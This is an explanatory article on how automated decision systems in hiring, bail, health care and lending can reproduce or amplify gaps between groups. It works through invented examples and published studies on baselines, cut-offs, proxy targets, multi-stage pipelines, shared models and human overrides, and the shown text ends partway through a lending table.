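# How automated decision systems amplify bias across a whole decision pipeline

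## What does it mean for a system to amplify bias rather than reproduce it?

An automated decision system is software that helps an organisation make decisions about people, such as whether to interview an applicant, release a defendant before trial, grant a loan, or send a social worker to a family's home. Most such systems contain a statistical model, which an engineer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a report on a Computing Community Consortium workshop at Harvard, traces the statistical prediction of reoffending to the 1920s and automated credit scoring to the middle of the last century. The scale is newer. One model can process thousands of applications and consistently repeat a mistake that a recruiter might have made only occasionally.

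People made the decisions in those past cases, sometimes unfairly, so a model can reproduce old discrimination. Researchers also worry that the system widens the difference between groups, which they call bias amplification. The term is harder to define than it sounds, mostly because the original difference could be measured at several points.

### An invented hiring case

Suppose that 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to a company every year, and that it has room to interview 720 of them. After years of having recruiters choose whom to interview, the company gives the records of their choices to an engineer, who trains a model on them. The model gives each new applicant a score that estimates how likely a recruiter would have been to invite that person. The system then advises "invite" for scores above a cut-off and "reject" for scores below it. A recruiter decides whether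 to follow the advice and sends the invitations. At the end of the year, the invitations go into the records, and the engineer trains the next model on them.

The decision pipeline is the full chain from data collection through the model, cut-off and human decision to the outcome a person receives. The score is a prediction, because it estimates an outcome. "Invite this person" is a recommendation, because it names the action to take, and a recruiter's decision against it is an override. The pipeline also contains a feedback loop, which means that its decisions change the people, data or outcomes on which its later decisions depend. This year's invitations, for example, shape next year's model through the training records, but there are other routes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) depicts the pipeline as a closed loop in which a decision can affect almost every part,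 including who uses the system, as when non-native speakers give up on a product that works badly for them.

In their last year without a model, the recruiters invited 400 applicants from group A (40%) and 320 from group B (32%) to interview. The disparity, or gap, is the difference between those rates, here 8 percentage points. Some people prefer to use the ratio of the rates, and one measure can improve while the other worsens. If the company halved its interviews and invited 21% of group A and 15% of group B, the gap would shrink to 6 points, but group B's rate would fall from 80% of group A's to 71%. The "four-fifths rule" in American employment guidelines treats a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact, so the company would no longer meet it.

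Some of the 8-point gap may reflect real differences between the applicants. Suppose 400 applicants from group A and 300 from group B were suitable for the job. The recruiters invited 70% of the suitable applicants in group A, 60% of those in group B, and 20% of the unsuitable applicants in both groups. The gap was therefore 10 points among suitable applicants and zero among unsuitable ones. Since 35% of all 2,000 applicants were suitable, the average gap was 3.5 points. This is the unwarranted disparity, the gap between people of different groups who have the same true outcome or potential for it. The other 4.5 points come from the different shares of suitable applicants in the two groups.

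*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) separates the disparity that bail decisions add in New York City from the disparity already present in defendants' measured risk. Judges there released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, the bail decision added 4.2 of those points, which is the gap between defendants with identical potential for pretrial misconduct. The rest may still reflect bias from earlier in the pipeline, because heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could itself produce a difference in measured risk, as the three economists note.

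No one could calculate the 3.5 points from the company's own files, because the company learns how well people work only if it hires them. Researchers call this problem selective labels, meaning that outcomes are observed only for people who received a certain decision. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in court, where nobody can see whether a defendant given cash bail would have offended if released without it. Researchers estimating unwarranted disparity have to work around this, usually by using some randomness in who decides which case.

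### Amplified compared with what?

An automated pipeline reproduces a disparity when the gap between groups is the same as in the process it learned from or replaced. It amplifies the disparity when the gap is larger than in some baseline, so "amplified" has no meaning unless the baseline is stated.

The company's second year with a model shows how much this matters. That year it invites 410 people from group A and 310 from group B, a gap of 10 points. The model it uses learned from the previous six years of records. Over the first five of those years, when recruiters worked alone, the gap narrowed from 16 points to 14, 13, 11 and finally 8. In the sixth, the first year with a model, it was 10. The gap for all six years pooled is 12.

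| Baseline | Gap in the baseline | Gap now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (six years of records) | 12 points | 10 points | Narrower by 2 |
| Human process just before automation | 8 points | 10 points | Amplified by 2 |
| Previous round (first year with a model) | 10 points | 10 points | Reproduced |

All three results are correct, so a manager who quotes the top row and a rejected applicant who quotes the middle row don't disagree about the facts.

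Computer scientists mostly use the training data as the baseline. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition in which a model amplifies bias when it makes certain predictions for some groups more often than the training statistics would suggest. In a photo collection discussed in *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021), 70% of the pictures with a keyboard showed a man, and in the model's predictions the figure was 83%. This baseline is convenient because it requires no view about what gap would be fair. But as *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out, a model that predicts a label at different rates for men and women shows no amplification if the rates match the data. This is a serious weakness for a hiring system, since a model could copy the 12-point gap exactly and show no amplification.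 Wang and Russakovsky warn that the measure treats the correlations in the data as the truth to aim for, and so is less suited to decisions about who gets what.

Measured amplification also depends on which training data serves as the baseline. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared Stable Diffusion's images of people in 62 occupations with the photographs the model was trained on, and measured how much further the share of women was from 50% in the generated images. Women made up 10% of the generated engineers and 25% of the engineers in the photographs, but only 10% in photographs whose captions, like the researchers' prompts, didn't mention gender. Captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. They named it in 68% of photographs of female mechanics, against 30% for male mechanics. Across all occupations,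 average amplification for the same model fell from 12.57 to 4.35 percentage points when the comparison used only captions without gender words and with wording close to the prompts. About two-thirds of the original figure therefore came from the choice of baseline.

Economists and policy researchers more often compare a system with whatever it replaced. This comparison also requires care, because the old method may not have been a person using judgment. *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022) examines which existing method of choosing whom to help an algorithm would replace. One possibility is that agencies were using fixed categories.

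Human processes can also amplify bias without automation. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) followed more than 200,000 reports of child maltreatment in Michigan through hotline screening and investigation. Screeners passed on calls about Black children 5 percentage points more often than calls about white children with the same potential for later maltreatment, a relative difference of 8%. Among the cases that reached them, investigators then placed Black children in foster care 1.7 points more often, a relative difference of 50%. Across both stages, the unwarranted disparity was 1.1 points, or 55%. Because foster care is rare, the gap in points is smaller after both stages than after screening alone, but the relative gap is several times larger. Baron and colleagues describe the investigators as amplifying the screeners' disparity, which is true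 on the relative measure.

The third baseline, the previous round, matters once a system's output becomes its own training data. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (2023) raises the concern that if each model exaggerates its data a little, the next one starts from worse data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, show with a toy example that this need not happen. In the example, photographs of female health workers give no clue to the job, and two-thirds are labelled "nurse" and one-third "doctor". A model that always picks the most likely label amplifies the bias, because it labels every new photograph "nurse" and tilts the next dataset further. A model trained on the same data that labels a random two-thirds as nurses only reproduces the bias, because the ratio stays the same. Taori and Hashimoto measure each later model against the original human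 labels rather than against its immediate predecessor. This is safer because a gap that grows by half a point a round looks like reproduction in each round-to-round comparison, even though it grows by five points over ten rounds.

### People, models, and people with models

It is as easy to be vague about what the system is as about the baseline to compare it with. Ben-Michael and colleagues distinguish three possibilities: human-alone, in which people decide without the model; model-alone, in which the model's output applies automatically; and human-with-model, in which people decide after seeing the output.

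Suppose the company's recruiters and its model each screen the same 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The recruiters alone would invite 400 from group A and 320 from group B, a gap of 8 percentage points. The model alone would invite 380 and 340, a gap of 4 points, because the engineer left group membership out of the inputs and the remaining inputs carry only part of the old difference. If the recruiters used the model but ignored it in a random share of cases, making their usual decisions in those cases, the gap would fall between 4 and 8 points, because the result would be a weighted average. But recruiters choose which recommendations to override. Suppose they reject 10 people from group A whom the model recommended and invite 40 whom it did not, while in group B they reject 40 and invite 10. The totals become 410 and 310, a gap of 10 points, which is wider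 than the recruiters or the model would produce alone, even though the recruiters agreed with the model in 95% of cases. If the override numbers for the two groups were swapped, the totals would be 350 and 370, putting group B ahead by 2 points.

So a fairness test of the model alone would find a gap of 4 points, although the company's applicants face a gap of 10. Outcomes in real systems can differ just as much from the model's outputs. In the trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received recommendations from a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of cases. The recommendation was cash bail in about 36% of cases. The judge imposed it in 25% of cases without the recommendations and 26% with them. These are overall rates, not gaps between groups, but they show how poorly an audit of the score would have described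 what happened to defendants.

A model can even fail a fairness test and lead to fairer decisions. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, work through a case in which a decision-maker believes that two groups differ by $\delta$ when they really differ by a smaller amount $\Delta$. A prediction that ignores group has a gap of zero. It also carries no information about the difference between the groups, so the decision-maker goes on believing in $\delta$, and the decisions show a gap of $\delta$, exactly as they would without help. A prediction that uses group has an average gap of $\Delta$, and the decisions then show an average gap of

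$$\frac{\sigma^2\delta + \frac{n}{2}\tau^2\Delta}{\sigma^2 + \frac{n}{2}\tau^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases, $\sigma^2$ the noise in individual outcomes and $\tau^2$ the decision-maker's uncertainty. With a believed difference of 10, a true difference of 2 and data that weigh three times as much as the prior belief, the gap in decisions is 4. The "fair" model leaves it at 10. The result assumes a decision-maker who updates beliefs correctly, which is generous to most people, but one counterexample is enough to sink the idea that a fair model guarantees fair decisions.

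The cut-off can also make a test of the score misleading, because it can turn a small gap in scores into a large gap in decisions. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim imagine a firm whose staff hired 49% of women and 51% of men. An accurate score based only on gender gives every woman 0.49 and every man 0.51, a gap of 2 percentage points. With a cut-off of 0.5, the firm hires all of the men and none of the women. They call this amplification. They use the term amelioration for the opposite case, in which a large gap in scores becomes a small gap in decisions.

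Narayanan (2025) concludes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that researchers should study the organisation along with its software. The examples above support this conclusion where a person makes the final decision, but "nebulous" may be too strong where an organisation applies a model's output automatically.

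### What critics fear and what defenders answer

Employers already use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to screen job applicants. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that these models exaggerate the biases of their training data and of the people who wrote it, that many of the biases grow from one generation of models to the next, and that people who work with a biased model pick up its preferences. These claims cover all three baselines, and each needs its own evidence. Part of the commentary's support for the claim about training data comes from image generators, where the findings of Seshadri and colleagues call for caution. It also cites evidence that doesn't depend on a comparison with training data. In selection tasks, language models developed preferences among invented groups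 of equal quality, which they can hardly have copied from anyone. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) makes the more modest claim that earlier tools for screening job applicants often reproduced inequities and sometimes amplified them.

Defenders of automated systems reply that people are biased too, and that the systems should be compared with them. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, complains that such comparisons are rare and says that where they exist, the machine is often less biased, even when trained on historical data. He attributes this to noise in human decisions. For example, recruiters might undervalue a group whose members are more likely to pass the job test, but sometimes pick them anyway because of the weather or a good mood. Those people do well, and a model that predicts test results can learn from these accidental experiments what the recruiters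 did not. The invented company's model can't learn this way because it predicts the recruiters' invitations instead of test results.

Consistency itself may help. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that a model trained only to imitate judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did. That finding concerns accuracy, and an algorithm can still produce a larger racial gap than judges do. *Measuring racial discrimination in algorithms* finds that a machine-learning algorithm with no data on race would recommend releasing white defendants in New York City 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants with identical potential for misconduct. Arnold and colleagues put the gap in judges' decisions at 4.2 points. A strict comparison would need the same defendants and the same overall release rate, and the 8-point figure describes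 a system in which the algorithm decides alone. Even so, comparing algorithms with human judges, as their defenders do, doesn't guarantee the result those defenders expect.

Cowgill's theory doesn't guarantee that a model will reduce bias. If the people who produced the training data were both biased and consistent, the data contain few accidental experiments to learn from, and the model will codify the bias or make it worse. He advises regulators worried about algorithms to look for settings where human bias was high and noise was low.

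## How can a small skew grow inside an automated pipeline?

A model is usually more consistent than recruiters or judges, and that consistency alone can widen a gap between groups before any person sees the model's output.

In Taori and Hashimoto's example of nurses and doctors, a model amplified bias by always picking the more likely label. Training for accuracy encourages this. Suppose that 60% of a collection's cooking photographs show a woman and 40% show a man, and that a model must name the cook's gender from pictures too blurred to show it. Answering "woman" every time is correct for 60% of the pictures, while answering "woman" at random 60% of the time is correct for only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model trained to be right as often as possible will therefore answer "woman" for every picture. The effect is smaller when some pictures are clear. If 80% of them show the cook's gender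 clearly and the model has to guess for the rest, 68% of its answers will be "woman". If all of them are clear, its answers will match the 60/40 split in the data.

### Image labels

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, found this growth in a model that labelled the activity in a photograph and the gender of the person doing it. Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the training photographs, but only 16% in the model's labels for new ones. Amplification averaged 5 percentage points across 212 activities, and 7.2 points across those in which one gender already made up more than 70% of the people. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, so some of the increases were large. A second model, which labelled objects, averaged 3.6 points. The activity model labelled only about 24% of scenes correctly, so many of its labels may have been guesses.

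Zhao and colleagues then constrained the models' gender ratios to stay close to those in the training data. This removed between 40% and 48% of the amplification and barely reduced accuracy. Wang and Russakovsky later found an even simpler fix. An object-labelling model gives each possible label a confidence score, and its developers set the score needed to apply a label. Changing only that threshold cut measured amplification in the object task from 0.040 to 0.001. Wang and Russakovsky also showed that the older measure could be negative, as if bias had shrunk, when it had actually grown. This happened when a model that had come to associate ovens with women predicted too few men with ovens.

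Hall and colleagues studied when models amplify bias by building a task in which they controlled the bias. They sorted images into two arbitrary classes for a model to tell apart, and inverted some of the images to create two groups. In one experiment they inverted 20% of one class and 80% of the other, so inversion was a useful but imperfect clue to the class. Amplification was strongest early in training, when the models relied on inversion and had not yet learned to recognise the objects. When the researchers swapped the roles, making the class easy to recognise and the group difficult, the models dampened the bias early in training instead.

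Model size also affected how much the bias grew. Small models amplified it a lot, probably because they could use only the easy clue. The largest models amplified it more than medium-sized ones, perhaps because they could use both clues and made more confident predictions.

Amplification therefore seems to occur mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the thing the model is supposed to predict. If this carries over to hiring, CV screening is at risk, because it is hard to tell from a CV how well someone will work and often easy to guess their gender. But Hall and colleagues tested only small images with two classes and two artificial groups, which are very different from CVs.

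Balancing the training data, an obvious remedy, does not always stop models from amplifying bias. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) reports that models amplified gender bias as much as before when men and women appeared equally often with each object in the training data. It attributes this to the many unlabelled features in images that correlate with gender, which nobody can balance directly.

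We can also look for the cause by counting errors. The share of a group that a model labels positive equals the true share, plus the false positives, minus the false negatives. A gap can therefore grow only if the errors differ between groups. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) applies this to software that marks the work of students who are still learning English. Suppose 40% of fluent students and 30% of learners deserve a high mark. The model gives undeserved high marks to 5% of fluent students and withholds deserved ones from 3%, while for learners the figures are 2% and 6%. The model then gives high marks to 42% of fluent students and 26% of learners, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 16. Such errors are likely when learners are a small part of the training data, because errors on a small group add little to the average error that training minimises.

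Image generators draw their outputs at random from a learned distribution instead of always choosing the likeliest one, but their outputs can still be more skewed than the training data. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) finds that changing the settings of the sampler, the procedure that produces a picture from the trained model, changes the amount of amplification without any retraining. *Position* (2026) reports that no current training method makes a generator show women in each profession as often as official American employment figures would imply, and that putting that share of women in the training images is not enough.

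Marin-Llobet and colleagues report that language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people, which is another skew that probably didn't start in the data.

### Where the cut-off falls

Choosing the more likely of two labels is the same as applying a 50% cut-off to a score. An organisation can choose any cut-off, and its choice greatly affects the gap.

Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that group A's average is 0.2 higher than group B's. This difference is small, since a random member of group A would outscore a random member of group B about 56% of the time.

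| Cut-off | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap in points | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 96.7% | 95% | 1.7 | 1.02 |
| Middle | 57.9% | 50% | 7.9 | 1.16 |
| High | 7.4% | 5% | 2.4 | 1.48 |
| Very high | 0.19% | 0.1% | 0.09 | 1.93 |

The gap in percentage points is widest at the middle cut-off, but the ratio of group A's selection rate to group B's keeps growing as the cut-off rises. If the groups are the same size, group A has $e^{0.2z-0.02}$ times as many people as group B at a score of $z$, measured from group B's average. That is 0.98 times as many at a score of 0 and 1.79 times as many at a score of 3, so a strict cut-off keeps only the part of the range where group A is most overrepresented. If an employer moved from the middle cut-off to the high one, group B's selection rate would fall from 86% of group A's to 67%, and the employer would fail the four-fifths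 rule simply because it had become more selective.

A very low cut-off has a similar effect on the people it excludes. In the top row of the table, it rejects 5% of group B and 3.3% of group A, a ratio of about 1.5. This matters for services that most applicants receive.

Two groups can have the same average score but very different selection rates. If the available data are less informative about group B, a model that accounts for this will give group B's members scores closer to the average. Suppose the average is 0 in both groups, but the standard deviation is 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B. A cut-off of 1 selects 10.6% of group A and 2.3% of group B. A cut-off of −1 favours group B, selecting 97.7% of its members and 89.4% of group A's.

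Plecko and Bareinboim offer a way to measure how much a cut-off adds to a gap. They count a "yes" as 1 and a "no" as 0, subtract the person's score, and call the result the margin complement:

$$M = \mathbf{1}(S \ge t) - S$$

Here $S$ is the score, $t$ is the cut-off, and the first term equals 1 if the score reaches the cut-off and 0 otherwise. In their imaginary firm, where every man scores 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the margin complement is 0.49 for men and −0.49 for women. The final gap is 100 points, of which 2 come from the firm's past hiring and 98 from the cut-off. The example is extreme because gender is the model's only input. With more inputs, the scores would spread out and a cut-off would rarely separate the groups completely.

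Plecko and Bareinboim then divide both parts of the gap by causal route. Gender might affect a decision directly or through something it influences, such as education. A third route covers background factors that are correlated with group membership but don't result from it. This division is useful because a cut-off can change how much each route contributes without changing the total.

In a variation on their example, suppose 50% of the women and 60% of the men who apply to a firm have a doctorate. Recruiters used to hire 60% of the women with doctorates and 10% of those without, compared with 65% and 15% for men. Overall, they hired 35% of women and 45% of men. The firm then trains a model on these records and sets the cut-off at 0.5, so it hires everyone with a doctorate and nobody else.

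| Route | Gap in past hiring | Added by the cut-off | Gap now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 points | −5 | 0 points |
| Through the doctorate | 5 points | +5 | 10 points |
| Total | 10 points | 0 | 10 points |

The cut-off has removed the direct discrimination and doubled the gap that runs through doctorates. An auditor who looked only at the total would miss both changes and conclude that the system had reproduced the old gap. Whether the result is an improvement depends on how much a doctorate matters for the job. American law sometimes lets employers use a criterion that produces a gap if the criterion is relevant to the business. Plecko and Bareinboim want regulators to specify whether this permission covers only the inherited part of the gap or also the part that the cut-off adds.

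They also tried the method on intensive care records from a Boston hospital, imagining a rule that kept the riskier half of patients in the most acute ward. By the direct route, Black patients were less likely than white patients to get a place, and the cut-off widened the gap. The other routes, which included diagnosis and chronic illness, favoured Black patients.

The method requires a correct account of what causes what, with no important hidden factors, which few organisations could guarantee. It also takes the "true outcome" as given. In the hiring example, that outcome is whom the recruiters hired, so their bias counts as inherited.

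### Predicting the wrong thing

A model can predict its target accurately and still be unfair if the target is a poor stand-in for what the organisation cares about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs, who could then get extra nursing and appointments. The algorithm didn't use race, but it predicted each patient's costs for the following year instead of how ill the patient would be.

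The system forecast cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because of unequal access to care. Black patients with the same predicted cost were therefore sicker. At the 97th percentile, where the system automatically put patients forward, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were in worse health.

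Two common checks would have missed the problem. The algorithm amplified almost nothing relative to the cost data, and a comparison of raw shares seemed to favour Black patients, who made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. The unwarranted disparity appears only when equally ill patients are compared. To estimate its size, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold to 46.5%.

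This simulation used patients' actual health, which cannot be known in advance, so a better algorithm would not reach 46.5%. The researchers also trained new models on the same hospital's data. A model that predicted total cost produced a highest-risk group that was 14.1% Black, and one that predicted chronic conditions produced a group that was 26.7% Black. Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions therefore nearly doubled the Black share, even though both models used the same kind of data and neither used race. Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected only a small part of the bias.

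Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the algorithm's manufacturer, which reproduced them on its own national data. Together they tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with a given score by 84%.

### One stage after another

Many organisations select people in several stages. An employer might use one model to screen CVs, another to score recorded interviews and a third to mark a test. Suppose each stage passes 50% of the people from group A who reach it and 40% of those from group B. Group B's pass rate is then 0.8 times group A's at each stage, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. After three stages, 12.5% of group A and 6.4% of group B remain, so the ratio has fallen to 0.512.

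This multiplication works only if the 0.8 ratio at each stage is measured on the people who reach that stage. If an auditor instead tests each stage on all the applicants, the ratios may not multiply. For instance, if all three stages used the same score and cut-off, each would have a ratio of 0.8 on the full pool, but everyone who passed the first would also pass the other two, so the final ratio would still be 0.8. Real stages often share some information, such as education and work history, so their combined ratio may fall between 0.8 and the multiplied figure.

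A later stage can also undo an earlier bias without anyone intending it. Suppose two groups are equally skilled, but the CV model passes the top 50% of group A and only the top 40% of group B. An accurate test then accepts everyone whose skill is in the top 20% of all applicants. The CV model has passed all of these people, so both groups end up with the same overall acceptance rate of 20%. On the test itself, 50% of group B's remaining candidates pass, compared with 40% of group A's, because the CV model has already removed more of group B's weaker candidates.

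Fair stages don't guarantee a fair pipeline either. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, prove this for equal opportunity, the standard that qualified people should have the same chance of success regardless of group. They also identify conditions under which fair stages do produce a fair pipeline. For example, suppose that each of two tests, if given to all applicants, would pass half of the qualified people in each group. In group A the same qualified people pass both tests, but in group B the results are unrelated, so only half of those who pass one test also pass the other. A pipeline that requires applicants to pass both tests then accepts 50% of qualified people from group A and 25% from group B.

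People who pass an earlier stage can also affect one another's chances at later ones. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) use the example of a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Suppose two equally able candidates each have a 50% chance of being hired. If the company always hires one of them alongside weaker colleagues and the other alongside a star, the first has a 50% overall chance of promotion and the second has none. Each stage looks fair on its own, because the two candidates are hired at the same rate and the best performer is always promoted. Dwork and colleagues prove that even with only two stages the unfairness can be arbitrarily large, and that simple audits can fail to detect it. They propose that designers account for the other stages when building each one.

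In *Systemic Discrimination* (2024), Bohren, Hull and Imas measure how unfairness at one stage affects the next. They define direct discrimination as treating people with identical files differently. Systemic discrimination arises when unfair decisions elsewhere have made the files different, and total discrimination includes both.

To measure these in hiring, Bohren and colleagues sent applications from invented workers to automotive firms in the United States. Among workers with no experience, those with distinctively white names got a callback 13 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Having one previous job raised the callback rate by about 10 points overall, and the racial gap among experienced workers was 4 points. That smaller gap doesn't include the greater trouble Black workers would have had getting the first job. When the economists accounted for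 this, using data on vacancies and on how often callbacks lead to employment, systemic discrimination made up about half of the total discrimination in the second round.

In their other experiment, a language model wrote recommendation letters for invented candidates from their CVs, and the wording differed between men and women. Real hiring managers then rated the applications. They gave men with letters written for men a 21% higher wage than women with letters written for women. When the women instead had the letters written for men, the difference was no longer statistically significant. An audit that gave managers identical files would have found little or no discrimination, because nearly all of it came from the letters.

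A later decision-maker who knows about an earlier bias can sometimes correct for it. If police charge one group more readily, for example, a court could give that group's criminal records less weight. But Bohren and colleagues note that such adjustments don't work when the records are less informative about one group than the other. In that case, someone has to collect better information about the first group or ignore some of what they know about the other.

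### Many employers, one model

People rejected by one employer can apply to another, but that helps less if both use the same model. Suppose ten employers each reject 50% of group A and 60% of group B. If their decisions are independent, about 0.1% of group A and 0.6% of group B are rejected by all ten. If they all use one model with the same inputs and cut-off, those figures rise to 50% and 60%. The gap between the groups grows from about half a percentage point to 10 points, although the ratio falls from about 6 to 1.2.

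According to a figure cited in *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same résumé-screening service. They may not all use the same model, since the supplier could fit a separate one for each client. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that shared algorithms carry risks in normal conditions, not only when an unexpected shock makes them all fail together.

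The effect on groups is less certain than the effect on individuals. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani (2022) used standard fairness datasets to test whether sharing parts of a system causes the same people to get bad outcomes from every system. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more uniform across systems, generally more so for individuals than for groups. Sharing a foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had mixed effects that depended on the adaptation method. A shared model could therefore shut some people out of a whole job market without much widening the average gap between groups.

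Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a single system can combine all the algorithms employers would otherwise have used and perform at least as well as those algorithms, often better. But if every employer follows the system's decision, an applicant it rejects is still rejected everywhere. To give that applicant a second chance, the system would have to return different answers to different employers.

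## How can a person and a model together produce a larger gap than either alone?

In the invented company, the recruiters' overrides produced a wider gap than the recruiters or the model would have produced alone. Theorists have described several other ways this can happen. Some can occur even when the model treats both groups identically, and the simplest can occur even when the people had previously treated both groups identically too.

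### The same advice, followed unequally

Suppose the judges in a county release 30% of defendants without cash bail, in both group A and group B. The county then buys a risk score that recommends release without cash bail for 90% of each group. This recommendation makes judges 18 percentage points more likely to release a defendant from group A without cash bail, but only 9 points more likely for one from group B. The score's harsher recommendations don't affect judges' decisions. The rate of release without cash bail rises to 46.2% for group A (30 + 0.9 × 18) and 38.1% for group B (30 + 0.9 × 9). The judges and the score together produce a gap of 8.1 points, although the judges had no gap before and the score's recommendations have none.

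The general formula is

$$\text{gap} = (h_A - h_B) + (r_A a_A - r_B a_B)$$

where $h$ is a group's rate of lenient decisions without the score, $r$ is the share of the group with a lenient recommendation, and $a$ is the effect of that recommendation on the judges. An audit of the score examines only $r$, which is the same for both groups here. Changing $r$ wouldn't solve the problem either. If the score recommended leniency for everyone in group B, the group's rate would rise only to 39%, still 7.2 points behind group A. In practice it might not rise even that far, because judges who saw the same recommendation in every case would probably stop paying attention to it.

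Both groups get more lenient decisions than before, so a county that tracked only group B's rate would count the score as a success. The difference between 18 and 9 doesn't prove that any judge is prejudiced, because group A's cases might go more often to judges who trust the score.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, cite field studies from Kentucky and Virginia in which judges' responses to a score differed by race. They ask what kind of advice could never widen a gap, however selectively decision-makers followed it. They measure the gap among people who deserve the favourable decision. In their model, the decision-maker either adopts the advice for a given kind of person or decides as before.

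Suppose judges are lenient toward 60% of deserving defendants in group A and 40% in group B. A score that recommends leniency for 70% of the deserving in each group is fair by itself. But if the judges follow it only for group A, the rates become 70% and 40%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 30. A score that recommends leniency for 50% of the deserving in each group is safer, because the gap shrinks to 10 points if the judges follow it for only one group and to zero if they follow it for both.

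The second score is safe because its rate lies between the judges' two rates. Ge and colleagues prove that advice can never widen the gap if it meets three conditions, and that any other advice could. First, for every type of defendant, the advice must be at least as favourable to the disadvantaged group as the judges are. Second, it must be no more favourable to the advantaged group than they are. Third, its own gap must be no larger than the judges' gap, which rules out a score that overshoots, such as one with rates of 10% for group A and 90% for group B.

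If the judges start with no gap, only advice that repeats their own decisions meets these conditions. This is why, in the county in the first example, any score that changed the judges' decisions could have opened a gap.

The conditions also have drawbacks. Safe advice can't correct judges who are too harsh on the advantaged group. It also has to take group membership into account, which may be illegal. And it can fail ordinary fairness tests. If the judges' decisions are already as accurate as possible but have a gap between groups, the only advice that matches their accuracy is to continue as before, and that advice would fail a fairness test. Ge and colleagues conclude that designers who want fairer and more accurate decisions may do better with a score that is unfair when considered on its own.

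They tested the idea on records of 22,433 sentencing decisions in Virginia, which in 2002 gave judges a risk score meant to divert low-risk offenders from prison. They estimated how each judge had sentenced before the score and when each judge followed it, then simulated other scores for 170 judges. With the most accurate score, sentencing became less fair for 54% of the judges. With the most accurate score that passed a conventional fairness test, it still became less fair for 14%, and less accurate for 27%. With the score designed to be safe, it became less fair for only two judges, by a negligible amount. The simulation assumes that judges would follow a new score in the same cases as the old one. The guarantee doesn't depend on that assumption, but it does require a good estimate of how the judges decided before the score.

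### Accurate advice leaves less to luck

People can also follow advice in the same way for everyone and still add a bias of their own, and improving the advice can then make that bias matter more. Khan (2023), in *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?*, imagines a lender whose software predicts each applicant's risk of default. The predictions contain random errors but no bias, and true risk has the same distribution among white and minority applicants. A loan officer adds a penalty to the prediction if the applicant belongs to a minority, and refuses the loan if the total exceeds a cut-off.

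For two applicants with the same true risk $y$, one white and one from a minority, the difference in the probability of refusal is

$$D(y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda - y}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda - \mu - y}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the cut-off, $\mu$ the penalty, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the prediction errors, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. The first term is the white applicant's chance of getting the loan, and the second is the minority applicant's.

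Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.1. The lender replaces its old software, which had a typical error of 0.2, with a model whose typical error is 0.05.

| True risk | Refused with old software (white, minority) | Gap in points | Refused with new model (white, minority) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 15.9%, 30.9% | 15.0 | 0.0%, 2.3% | 2.3 |
| 0.45 | 40.1%, 59.9% | 19.7 | 15.9%, 84.1% | 68.3 |
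| 0.60 | 69.1%, 84.1% | 15.0 | 97.7%, 100.0% | 2.3 |

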